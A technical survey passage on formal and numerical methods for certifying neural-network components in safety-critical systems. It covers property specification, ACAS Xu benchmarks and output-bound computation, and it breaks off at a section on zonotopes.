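# Formal and Numerical Methods for Assuring the Safety of Neural-Network Components

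## What has to be shown about a neural-network component

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which engineers fit to example data instead of programming by hand. Manufacturers now want to install such networks in equipment whose failure could injure people. *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), covers networks that transcribe air traffic controllers' speech, find damage on parked aircraft and keep drones clear of other traffic. Before an authority approves such equipment, the manufacturer has to produce evidence that it is safe. Formal and numerical methods supply part of that evidence by calculating which outputs the network can give over whole ranges of inputs, or how often those outputs will be wrong.

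### The network and the system around it

The networks in question mostly pass their input forward through a series of layers. A layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of biases b and applies a simple function, the activation function, to each result. The commonest activation function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero:

h = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

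The list h is the input of the next layer. Since each ReLU either passes its number on unchanged or gives zero, the input space falls into regions, and inside any one region the whole network reduces to a single linear formula. A network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ such regions, which is why exact analysis gets expensive. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, a survey of certification methods, use an example small enough to work by hand. Its first output y depends on two inputs through two intermediate neurons:

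z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂).

For the input (1, −1) this gives z₁ = 0, z₂ = 2 and y = 6.

Training is the search for good values of W and b. An algorithm compares the network's outputs with the correct answers in the training data and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, many thousands of times. The developers then freeze the weights and install a fixed function, which always gives the same output for the same input, apart from small numerical differences between computers. The NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) calls this a static model, and EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning excludes networks that continue to learn in service. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) points out that the description of the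 network that developers hand over for implementation contains no learning rate or loss function. This separation makes the assessor's task easier, because a proof about the frozen function holds regardless of how the weights were produced. However, retraining produces a different function, so the developers must then run every proof again.

The component is the trained network with its fixed weights, which is one part of a larger system. The system also includes sensors, software that prepares the network's input and interprets its output, perhaps a monitor, and often a pilot or driver. EASA's corresponding unit, the AI/ML constituent, also includes this input and output software. A wrong output from the network becomes dangerous only through the rest of the system.

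Engineers also have to state the conditions in which the component is meant to work, called its operational design domain. For a camera-based network, these include the weather, the time of day, and the brightness, contrast and blur of the image. EASA notes that the permitted range of one parameter may depend on the value of another, so a fixed range for each parameter may not be enough to describe the domain. The domain determines which inputs a proof has to cover, and the proof establishes nothing about other inputs.

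The component's requirements specify what it must do within that domain. Engineers derive them step by step from the requirements on the aircraft and then on the system. A safety assessment sorts the possible failures by the severity of their consequences. The severity determines the tolerable hazard rate, meaning the expected number of dangerous events per hour of operation. For a failure that could destroy a large airliner, the customary limit is about one in a billion flight hours. The severity also determines the assurance level, which sets how rigorously the developers must work. In aviation, level A is the most demanding. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe a network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. It has level D because the pilot only receives advice and stays in control.

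Data scientists judge networks by other measures, mainly the average error on a set of examples, and Agogino and colleagues warn that these do not readily relate to safety objectives. Suppose a network gives a wrong output for one input in a thousand, which many developers would consider excellent. If it runs ten times a second, it gives about 36 wrong outputs an hour. Whether any of them matters depends on how large the errors are, whether they occur in a row and what the rest of the system does with them, none of which can be determined from the average.

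### Why ordinary software evidence falls short

Approval of conventional aviation software depends largely on traceability and structural coverage. Traceability means that developers can link each piece of code to the requirement it serves. If code serves no requirement, somebody has to explain why it is there.

A neural network's code consists of matrix multiplications and looks much the same whether the network finds runways or estimates weights. The learned numbers determine the network's behaviour, but no single number corresponds to a requirement. Agogino and colleagues also find that the detailed requirements on a perception network are only implicit in the examples it learned from, and that engineers cannot readily trace a general requirement such as "detect the runway" to a collection of images.

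Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have executed. In an ordinary program, code that no test reaches points to a missing test or a function nobody asked for. A neural network has almost no such code. Bezzecchi and colleagues observe that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so one test case can achieve 100% coverage. Even the two branches of the ReLU are easy to cover. If the program loops through the neurons, they all share the same line of code, and one input that leaves some neurons positive and others at zero takes both branches.

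Developers of the most critical avionics software use a stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), according to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains that the tests must show that each condition can change the decision on its own. If a valve should open only when both the pressure and the temperature are high, three tests are enough: one with both high, one with only the pressure high, and one with only the temperature high.

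Several research groups have tried to apply the idea to networks. The simplest measure, neuron coverage, requires that each hidden neuron be active in at least one test. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) formally defines the sign-sign version of MC/DC, which treats a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as conditions. For each pair of condition and decision neurons, the developers need two tests between which both neurons change sign while the other neurons in the condition neuron's layer keep theirs.

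*Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) raises two objections to MC/DC coverage for neural networks. The first is that full coverage is trivial for networks with the smooth activation function tanh, which has no branches, and intractable for networks with ReLU, where every neuron is a branch. The second, which seems to apply to medium-sized and large networks alike, is that nobody assigns a meaning to an individual neuron, whereas a condition in written code marks a situation that the programmer chose to distinguish.

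<!-- Correction to the last sentence above, which came out garbled. It should read: "The other objection applies to networks of any size: a condition in written code marks a situation that the programmer chose to distinguish, whereas nobody assigns a meaning to an individual neuron." -->

*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) argues for these measures on the grounds that they resemble established ones and are therefore more likely to enter certification procedures. That is a reason to expect their acceptance, but it does not answer the objection about meaning, because a set of tests can activate every neuron and still miss the inputs for which the network goes wrong.

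### Proof, numerical analysis and testing

Testing shows with certainty how a network behaves only on the inputs tried. Kwiatkowska and Zhang reproduce a dashboard photograph in which changing a single pixel turns the network's answer from red traffic light to green. A test on the original photograph would not have revealed this error. Developers also cannot try every input. Five 16-bit sensor readings allow 2⁸⁰ different inputs, which would take about 38 billion years to test at a million per second. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) concludes that no finite test set can certify correctness over a large input space. Testing is still indispensable because it can use the real sensors and computer, and can include conditions such as fog that nobody can fully write down as a formula.

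Numerical analysis of a network's behaviour produces either bounds or estimates. A bound is a value that the true quantity cannot exceed, or cannot fall below. An estimate, such as a failure probability calculated from random samples, may be too high or too low. It needs a confidence level, and it holds only if the samples resemble the inputs the network receives in operation.

A formal proof covers every input in a stated set, including those no one thought to test. It starts from a property, a precise statement of the form "for every input x in the set X, the output f(x) lies in the set Y". In the most studied example, local robustness, X contains all inputs within a distance ε of a given input, and Y contains the outputs that lead to the same, correct decision. A verifier, the program that attempts the proof, may prove the property, refute it with a counterexample, or stop without an answer.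 Many verifiers compute bounds on the network's outputs over X, so proof and numerical analysis overlap. If a property limits how large an output may be, an upper bound within that limit proves the property.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves or refutes the property. To see the difference in the small network above, let both inputs range from −1 to 1 and let the property be y ≤ 7.

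- Bounding each neuron separately: z₁ ≤ 2 and z₂ ≤ 2, so y ≤ 2 + 3 × 2 = 8, and the proof fails.
- Exact maximum: y = 6, at the input (1, −1), so the property is true.

The bound is too high because it adds two maxima that cannot occur together. The value of z₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ = 1, and z₂ reaches 2 only when x₂ = −1. If the property were y ≤ 5 instead, the bound of 8 would again fail to prove it, but the property would be false, with the input (1, −1) as a counterexample. A failed proof is therefore evidence of neither a fault nor safety. A complete verifier would settle both cases, but its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network, as *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* notes of the early verifier Reluplex.

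### Where the methods fit in development

Aviation engineers picture conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to code and up the right side through successive tests. In 2020 EASA and Daedalean, a Zurich start-up, extended the V to a W for machine learning. Engineers train and verify the network in the first V, then turn it into a program on the aircraft's computer in the second.

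Engineers first set the requirements by defining the operational design domain and writing checkable properties. They then collect and label data and divide it into separate sets for training, tuning and final testing. Statistical methods can compare the spread of the data with the domain, but *Machine Learning Application Approval* found that every method tested still needed rigorous expert analysis. Next, developers train the network. Those who intend to prove properties later can use certified training, which minimises a bound on the worst-case error.

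Most of the methods are used alongside ordinary tests to verify the trained model. They bound its outputs, search for proofs and counterexamples, and estimate its probability of failure. In *IPC Project ForMuLA*, EASA and Collins Aerospace applied formal methods at this step to a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings. They could check its stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but concluded that the tools need further development before they can handle models with many inputs. If the results are poor, the developers return to the data or the training. EASA cautions that this repetition may invalidate the test set, in which case they have to replace it. Repeated training against a property does not weaken a proof of that property, because the proof covers the whole input set.

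Implementation converts the frozen network to run on the target computer, perhaps with coarser arithmetic, which can change its outputs. Verification therefore has to show that the installed model still has the required properties. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) uses interval bounds in this second V to compute the range of each intermediate layer and compare it with the required limits. Integration then connects the component to its sensors and the rest of the system, where reachability analysis can track the effect of its outputs over time. Agogino and colleagues point out that engineers may also have to redefine the whole system's operating environment if the network performs too poorly in some conditions.

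### Performance indicators

Assessors receive the results as performance indicators, which are figures about the component or the system that serve as safety evidence. The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) lists stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability among the properties to check, and the indicators below partly overlap with that list. Two of these indicators are easy to misread. Certified accuracy combines proof with sampling, because each proof covers the surroundings of one test input and the percentage depends on which inputs the test set contains. The proved share of the domain is measured by volume, and a system may spend most of its operating time in the small part that remains unproved.

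| Indicator | Question it answers | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Output bound | How large or how small can the output become? | Every input in the stated set |
| Robustness radius | How far can this input change with the decision certain to stay the same? | All inputs within that distance of one given input |
| Certified accuracy | For what share of test inputs is the decision correct and provably robust at distance ε? | The surroundings of the test inputs |
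| Proved share of the domain | Over how much of the operational design domain does a proof of the property exist? | The proved regions only |
| Failure probability with confidence | How often will the component violate its requirement, and how certain is that figure? | Inputs that follow the assumed distribution |
| Reachable set | Which outputs can the network give, or which states can the system enter? | Every input or starting state in the stated set |

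## Turning a safety requirement into a checkable property

To translate a requirement into a property, engineers must specify the set X of inputs it applies to and the set Y of outputs it permits. *Standardization of Neural Networks Verification*, by Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, calls these the pre-condition and the post-condition. X is usually a box, which sets a lower and an upper limit for each input, or a union of boxes. Many verifiers search for a counterexample, which is an input in X whose output lies outside Y. The yearly contest between verifiers uses this convention. Each task file describes a counterexample, and a tool proves the property by showing that no input fits the description (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

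To turn a safety requirement into a checkable property, engineers have to settle details that ordinary wording leaves open. For example, "Never report that the way is clear when another aircraft is approaching head-on" doesn't specify the distances, angles and speeds at which it applies.

### Types of property

For a network that gives each class k a score fₖ, and an input x whose correct class is c, local robustness reads:

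for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε: f_c(x′) > fₖ(x′) for all k ≠ c.

The norm ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change in any single input, so bounding it by ε allows each input to change by up to ε independently of the others.

A network that estimates a quantity has no classes, so engineers set a permitted band around the right answer instead. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, allows 5% noise on the inputs and combines the lower limit l and the upper limit u into one number:

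g(x′) = max(f(x′) − u(x), l(x) − f(x′)).

The property holds exactly when the maximum of g over the noisy inputs is zero or less. If the noise is bounded at 5% of each reading, the bound is zero when the reading is zero, and the proof then covers no noise on that input.

Aviation engineers and data scientists use different terminology. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023) uses "stability" for a network's response to small disturbances around training points, and reserves "robustness" for its response to inputs near the boundary of the operational design domain. An assessor and a data scientist may therefore expect different evidence from a "proof of robustness".

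An output range limits the result over a whole region, without reference to any example:

for every x ∈ X: l ≤ f(x) ≤ u.

Monotonicity requires the output to move in a known direction when one input rises and the others stay the same. A wetter runway, for instance, should never shorten an estimated braking distance:

for all x, x′ ∈ X: if x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ and x′ⱼ = xⱼ for all j ≠ i, then f(x′) ≥ f(x).

The small network from the earlier hand-worked example, y = ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂), is monotone in x₁ but not in x₂. Raising x₂ from −1 to 1 lowers y from 6 to 2 when x₁ = 1, but raising x₂ from 0 to 1 increases y from 0 to 1 when x₁ = 0.

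A bounded rate of change limits how steeply the output can respond:

for all x, x′ ∈ X: |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ L ‖x′ − x‖∞.

For the small network, L is 6, so a disturbance of 0.1 on both inputs can change y by at most 0.6 at any input point. This guarantee is stronger than local robustness, which covers only the area around one input point.

Engineers who retrain a network or convert it to coarser arithmetic can also compare the new version g with the old one:

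for every x ∈ X: |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ δ.

Monotonicity and bounded rate of change each relate two runs of the same network. Specialists call these hypersafety properties, and *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* applies them to networks that estimate the distance an aircraft needs to stop.

If engineers have a trusted way to calculate the right answer r(x), they can replace g with r and bound the error directly. In a presentation published by MathWorks, Collins Aerospace does this for networks with few inputs by dividing the input space into regions and trying to prove that the error stays below a threshold in each one.

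### Two properties of the ACAS Xu networks

ACAS X is a family of systems that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions, and ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu looks up its advice in a precomputed table, but such tables are hard to fit on certified avionics hardware (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026, *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*). Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table in less memory, with one network for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude. Each network has 300 hidden ReLUs in six layers.

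The five inputs describe the encounter as seen from above:

- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder, in feet
- θ, the direction in which the intruder lies, relative to the aircraft's own heading, in radians
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, in radians
- v_own and v_int, the two speeds in feet per second

The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Katz and colleagues published ten properties of these networks in 2017, together with the verifier Reluplex, and researchers have used the properties as a standard test since.

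Property 1 concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower. The score for "clear of conflict" must then stay at or below 1,500:

if 55,947.691 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760, −π ≤ θ ≤ π, −π ≤ ψ ≤ π, 1,145 ≤ v_own ≤ 1,200 and 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 60, then y_clear ≤ 1,500.

The odd distance becomes a round number when the software scales the inputs. It subtracts 19,791.091 from ρ and divides by 60,261, which turns 55,947.691 into exactly 0.6. The speed limits become 0.45 and −0.45. The researchers seem to have chosen round numbers on the network's scale rather than distances and speeds that matter to a pilot. The resulting encounter is unusual, with an unmanned aircraft flying faster than the speed of sound at sea level and an intruder moving at less than 66 km/h.

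Property 3 concerns an intruder straight ahead and coming closer. As the documentation of the verification toolkit DNNV puts it in words, the score for "clear of conflict" must not be the lowest:

if 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, 3.10 ≤ ψ ≤ π, 980 ≤ v_own ≤ 1,200 and 960 ≤ v_int ≤ 1,200, then y_clear > min(y_weak left, y_weak right, y_strong left, y_strong right).

A counterexample is an input in this box for which y_clear is no higher than any of the other four scores.

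These inequalities cover much less than the requirement's wording suggests. The aircraft close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they are less than a second from meeting, and no turn would help much. The condition on ψ also covers only half of the nearly head-on headings. An intruder's heading can deviate to either side of exactly opposite, but the box leaves out deviations to one side, where ψ is near −π.

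The right answer may also depend on information outside the five inputs. Katz and colleagues exempted three networks from property 3. These networks are used when the aircraft are at least a minute from reaching the same altitude, so "clear of conflict" may be correct even with an intruder straight ahead. The competition now checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, which is reasonable for comparing verifiers, but a counterexample to property 3 on one of the exempted networks may reveal a fault in the property rather than in the network.

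Such checks can still uncover unwanted behaviour. Cofer reports that a collision-avoidance network from Boeing always turned the aircraft away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but did not turn it away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

### Remaining life of a bearing

Collins Aerospace's system estimates a bearing's remaining life from several sensors' readings over a window of time. According to EASA, the estimates are used for maintenance on the ground. The published version has three convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights repeatedly along the time series. The networks have 400 to 800 inputs and 60,000 to 262,000 parameters.

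Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, formalised two main requirements. Small disturbances of the readings should change the estimate only slightly (stability), and the estimate should move in the expected direction as the signs of wear increase (monotonicity). Ideally both would hold for every possible series of readings. The researchers replaced these global properties with local ones at the points of the test dataset, because existing tools can handle those efficiently. For a recorded series x, the local properties look roughly like this:

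- Stability: if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ p|xᵢ| for the disturbed readings and the others stay the same, then |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ η.
- Monotonicity: if the readings that rise with wear increase by up to a share s, then f(x′) ≤ f(x).

Here p is the permitted disturbance and η is the permitted change in the estimate. Since x is a fixed recording, f(x) is a known number, and the verification problem has only one unknown input. The drawback of fixing x is that the monotonicity property compares each shifted series only with the original recording, not with other shifted series.

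Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, released the networks, the test data and a procedure for generating properties. The procedure picks recordings at random from the test data and centres each range on a real measurement, with a chosen percentage as its width. In the competition's version, the stability properties disturb between 2 and 16 inputs by 5% to 40%, and the monotonicity properties use shifts of 5% to 20%. A third type, "if-then" properties, requires the estimated life to fall within an expected range whenever the inputs lie in certain ranges. The competition's set contains 62 tasks.

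Even the largest of these stability properties keeps at least 96% of the inputs at their recorded values, whereas real sensor noise affects all the readings. Kirov and colleagues combined bound computation with simulations that search for counterexamples, and judged the approach applicable to their estimator. They did not establish how closely the local properties approximate the global one, leaving that for later work. Until this is known, a complete set of local proofs supports the global requirement much as a very thorough test campaign would.

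### Choosing ε

For an ordinary sensor, engineers can derive ε from the errors they expect in service. They add up the sensor's stated error, its drift between calibrations and any rounding, and convert the total to the network's scale. Suppose a pressure sensor covers 0 to 500 kilopascals with a total error of 2 kilopascals, and the software scales this range to 0 to 1. Then ε is 2/500 = 0.004. Another input may need a quite different value, so using one ε for all inputs is often only a convenience.

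ε also has an upper limit. If two inputs a distance d apart require different answers, no network can be robust around both with an ε of d/2 or more, because the sets of inputs within ε of each one then overlap.

Published benchmarks often choose the disturbance size ε for other reasons. For a set of networks that predict power flows in an electricity grid, the proposers adjusted ε according to whether a simple search could easily find a counterexample. They acknowledge that the disturbance does not exactly match physical laws. Adjusting ε this way makes the tasks suitably difficult for a contest, but it gives an assessor no reason to accept the same value.

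The choice of ε has a large effect on the reported figures. The 2026 competition includes image classifiers with the same architecture, trained for different values of ε. Certified accuracy is 66.04% at 2/255 (two steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255) and 35.49% at 8/255. A certified accuracy cannot be interpreted without its ε, and engineers should fix ε based on the operating conditions before they see the results.

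### Fog, moved cameras and other changes to an image

A pixel-wise ε suits small, independent errors in each pixel, such as electronic noise. It is a poor description of fog. In a simple model, uniform haze mixes each pixel x, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the haze's own brightness a:

x′ = t·x + (1 − t)·a.

With t = 0.8 and white haze (a = 1), a dark pixel of 0.1 rises to 0.28, a change of 46 brightness steps. A robustness proof at 8/255 covers this pixel only when t is above about 0.97, when the haze is barely visible. Raising ε to 46/255 would cover the haze, but also every image in which each pixel changes independently by up to 46 steps, including patterns that no weather could produce. A network that works well in haze may fail on one of those patterns, and the proof would then fail too.

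Moving the camera is even worse, because shifting the image by one pixel can turn a black pixel next to a sharp edge white. That is the largest change a pixel can undergo, even though the scene is the same.

One remedy is to use the physical cause as the input. Engineers add the haze formula as an extra layer in front of the network and let t range from 0.8 to 1, so the verifier searches one dimension instead of thousands. Real fog obscures distant objects more than near ones, so a more faithful formula also needs the distance to whatever each pixel shows.

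The MetaRoom benchmark applies this idea to a camera on an indoor robot. It uses a dense three-dimensional scan of each room to calculate the pictures the camera would take from slightly different positions, and the network must assign each picture one of 20 object labels. The competition's version gives the verifier a box defined by the lowest and highest value of each pixel over the movement. The box has 5,376 dimensions although the camera moves in only one, so it again contains many pictures that no camera position could produce.

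The movements can be as small as 0.00001 metres (a hundredth of a millimetre) forwards or backwards, or 0.00025 degrees of rotation. The vibration of a moving robot would usually exceed that distance. Covering one centimetre of travel with ranges of ±0.00001 metres would take 500 proofs for a single starting image, and covering one degree of rotation as well would take a million. A proof at this scale is mathematically sound and useful for comparing tools, but it is too narrow to support a claim that the robot recognises objects while it moves.

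Where no formula describes the change, researchers can train a generative model, a network that produces images from a few numbers. One benchmark joins such a model to a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft. The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent changes in the surroundings. Another benchmark joins a generator that draws a vehicle at a chosen distance ahead to a network that estimates the distance from the picture. The property requires the estimate to be close to the chosen distance.

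These proofs cover every image that the generator can produce from the stated inputs. If the generator never produces images with a low sun or a wet runway, the proofs do not cover those conditions, however wide the input ranges are. Engineers therefore need separate evidence that the generated images resemble what the camera will record.

Text needs a different approach because words cannot be changed by small numerical amounts. The safeNLP benchmark uses questions to chatbots, such as whether the user is talking to a machine. Each sentence and its paraphrases are converted into lists of 30 numbers, called embeddings. The verifier has to prove that a small classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box that contains these embeddings. The box may leave out paraphrases that were not generated and include sentences with a different meaning. Checking samples can reveal both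 errors, but the proof does not rule them out.

### Why perception is harder to specify

All these methods start from an example with a known correct answer. Nobody can write a formula that identifies which of all possible arrangements of pixels contain a pedestrian. If such a formula existed, engineers could program it directly and would hardly need the network. There is also no formula for the set of all images that a camera might record on a public road. A perception requirement therefore lacks both X and Y.

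Researchers avoid this problem by verifying the network's behaviour near labelled examples. A person labels an image as containing a pedestrian, and the property requires the network to give that answer for slightly altered versions of the image. The proof depends on the label, so if the person made a mistake, the verifier can prove that the network robustly gives the wrong answer.

Proofs around more examples would still not cover every image, because a new image may be far from all of them. Cofer calls perception the hardest use of neural networks to verify, because of both the size of the networks and their requirements. Faster verifiers would help with the size but would not supply the missing definition. When a network has only a few physical inputs, properties can cover its entire operating range. For example, one set of control benchmarks has two to six inputs and properties that cover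 the whole bounded state space.

### Writing the property down

Most verifiers read properties in a common format, VNN-LIB, and read the network from a separate file. Version 1.0 assumed one network with one input and one output, so it could not directly express monotonicity between two free inputs or a comparison of a network with its retrained successor. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) add in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that version 1.0 lacked a precise grammar, an agreed mathematical meaning and a way to state the number format, so different tools accepted incompatible variants.

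Users worked around these limits by altering the network. Because the permitted output in the taxiing benchmark depends on the input, its creators added connections that copy the inputs to the output. Others merged two networks into one file. Roy and colleagues object that the merged file is not the one that runs in service, and that the verifier cannot reuse bounds from one copy of the network for the other.

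Version 2.0 lets users declare several networks, each with several inputs and outputs, and refer to values inside a network. They can mark two declarations as the same network, or as networks with the same structure and different weights. Apart from the version line and the input ranges, a search for a violation of monotonicity in the first of two inputs looks like this:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input a float32 [2])
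  (declare-output fa float32 [1]))
(declare-network f_again
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input b float32 [2])
  (declare-output fb float32 [1]))
(assert (<= a[0] b[0]))
(assert (== a[1] b[1]))
(assert (> fa[0] fb[0]))
```

The last three lines describe the counterexample, in which b's first input is at least as large as a's and their second inputs are equal, but b's output is lower. The 2026 competition included 50 monotonicity tasks and 50 comparisons of similar networks, all based on ACAS Xu and available only in the new version.

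VNN-LIB still describes the numbers that enter and leave the network, usually after scaling. Engineers think in metres and degrees, and converting by hand can introduce errors. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap. Their language, also called Vehicle, lets engineers write the property in physical units along with the scaling formula, and it generates the verifier's input. It also translates the same specification into a training objective and a form that a general proof assistant can use in proofs about the rest of the system.

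Their example is a car that has to stay on a road 6 units wide in a crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 unit per time step, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. While the car is on the road, it is at most 3 units from the centre, so the sensor reads at most 3.25 either way. The researchers proved that the car never leaves the road if the controller f meets one condition on the current reading x and the previous reading p:

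if |x| ≤ 3.25 and |p| ≤ 3.25, then |f(x, p) + 2x − p| < 1.25.

The network receives readings scaled from the range −4 to 4 to the range 0 to 1, so x = 8x₀ − 4 and p = 8x₁ − 4. Substituting these gives the statement for the verifier:

if 0.09375 ≤ x₀ ≤ 0.90625 and 0.09375 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.90625, then 2.75 < f + 16x₀ − 8x₁ < 5.25.

Vehicle turns this requirement into two searches, one for a violation of each limit. The numbers in these searches are not in physical units, so few reviewers would see how they relate to the road or notice a wrong one. Reviewers can instead check the version in physical units, which leads directly to the safety claim about the car.

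### Signs of a bad specification

A proof that succeeds at once is suspect because the input set X may be empty. If someone has swapped a lower and an upper limit, for example, no input satisfies both, and the verifier correctly reports that X contains no counterexample. Engineers can detect this by removing the condition on the output and running the search again. If X is not empty, the verifier should find an input immediately.

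Another check is to ask whether a network that ignores its input would pass. A constant output is stable, has a rate of change of zero and satisfies monotonicity as defined above. It can also satisfy some of the ACAS Xu properties. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" not have the highest score in the situation of property 1, and property 4 requires that it not have the lowest when a slower aircraft is flying ahead in the same direction. A network that always gives 1,000 to "clear of conflict", 500 to a weak left turn and 2,000 to the other advisories would satisfy properties 1 to 4, yet order a left turn in every encounter. The competition checks each of properties 5 to 10 on a single network, so for at least 39 of the 45 networks it checks nothing that would exclude this behaviour. Requiring different advisories in different situations, or limiting the error, would exclude it.

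Engineers should also compare the ranges in X with the operational design domain. Werner and colleagues require the domain to include the distribution of each operating parameter as well as its range, which helps reveal a property that covers only rare conditions. Converting the limits back into physical units and working through one encounter by hand is often enough to spot such a property, as the supersonic aircraft in property 1 shows.

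Finally, a counterexample may expose an error in the property. If a domain expert considers the network's answer to that input correct, then X is too wide or Y is too narrow. The engineers should record why they changed the property, because narrowing X until the proof succeeds can hide a real fault.

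## Computing bounds on a network's output

Finding a network's exact maximum over an input set X can take exponential time, so most verifiers calculate a bound instead. The methods differ mainly in how much information they keep about the way the intermediate values depend on one another. A network with two hidden neurons is enough to compare them:

x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1]
z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂
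y = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂)

Here z₁ and z₂ are the values before the ReLU, whereas in the earlier hand-worked example they were the values after it. This network is so small that algebra gives its exact range. Since ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2, and |x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂| is twice the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|,

y = x₁ + max(|x₁|, |x₂|).

The output therefore ranges from 0 to 2, and it equals 2 everywhere on the edge x₁ = 1.

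### Interval propagation

The simplest method keeps a lowest and a highest value for each neuron. If each input xⱼ lies within rⱼ of a centre cⱼ, the results of the layer Wx + b lie between

Wc + b − |W|r and Wc + b + |W|r,

where |W| is the matrix W without its minus signs. The ReLU then turns a range [l, u] into [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. For the example:

- z₁ = 0 ± (1 × 1 + 1 × 1), so z₁ lies in [−2, 2].
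- z₂ = 0 ± (1 × 1 + 1 × 1), so z₂ lies in [−2, 2].
- ReLU(z₁) and ReLU(z₂) each lie in [0, 2].
- y lies in [0 + 0, 2 + 2] = [0, 4].

The lower bound is exact, but the upper bound is twice the true maximum. As in the earlier example, the calculation adds two maxima that cannot occur together, because it treats z₁ and z₂ as independent even though they share their inputs. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice, so it is practical for almost any network.

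### Linear relaxation with backward substitution

CROWN, a method from Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, bounds each neuron by two straight lines instead of two numbers. For a ReLU whose input ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the lines are

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with any α from 0 to 1.

A ReLU neuron is unstable if its input z can have either sign. If the range of z lies entirely on one side of zero, the neuron is stable and needs no approximation, because its output is either always z or always 0.

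In the example l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is 2(z + 2)/4 = 0.5z + 1. The tool starts at the output and substitutes backwards until only the inputs remain:

- y ≤ (0.5z₁ + 1) + (0.5z₂ + 1)
- y ≤ 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 2
- y ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

This time x₂ cancels, because the formulas still record that it raises z₁ and lowers z₂ by the same amount. The remaining error comes from the lines, which are exact at z = −2 and z = 2 but 1 too high at z = 0. On the edge x₁ = 1, z₁ and z₂ always add up to 2, so the two lines cannot both be exact at once, and their errors always add up to 1.

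In a larger network, some of the coefficients are negative. For an upper bound, the tool uses the upper line wherever the coefficient is positive and the lower line wherever it is negative. The result is a linear formula a·x + d, whose largest value over a box with centre x₀ and half-width ε is

a·x₀ + ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …) + d.

Intervals gave an upper bound of 8 for the earlier network y = ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂). Kwiatkowska and Zhang use backward substitution to obtain an upper bound of 7, which is just tight enough to prove y ≤ 7.

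The slope α of the lower line is free, and the best choice depends on the question. To bound y in the example from below:

y ≥ α(x₁ + x₂) + α(x₁ − x₂) = 2αx₁ ≥ −2α.

With α = 0 this gives the exact minimum of 0, and with α = 1 it gives −2. If the property concerns y − x₁ instead, the formula becomes (2α − 1)x₁. Then α = 0.5 gives the exact minimum of 0, while α = 0 and α = 1 both give −1.

The original CROWN uses a rule to choose each neuron's slope. Its successor α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent until the bound is good enough. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the tool can stop at any time. Ladner and colleagues report that the verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, optimises the slopes for the intermediate layers and the output together.

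Backward substitution takes more computation than using intervals because each pair of lines depends on the neuron's range, l to u, and finding good ranges requires a separate substitution from every layer. For L layers of n neurons each, this takes roughly L²n³ multiplications, compared with Ln² for running the network once. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless bounded networks of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on a single processor core. Optimising the slopes repeats much of the calculation at every step.

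### Zonotopes

A zonotope describes a set by a centre c and a list of directions g₁, …, g_q, which specialists call generators:

x = c + g₁β₁ + … + g_qβ_q, where each factor βᵢ lies between −1 and 1.

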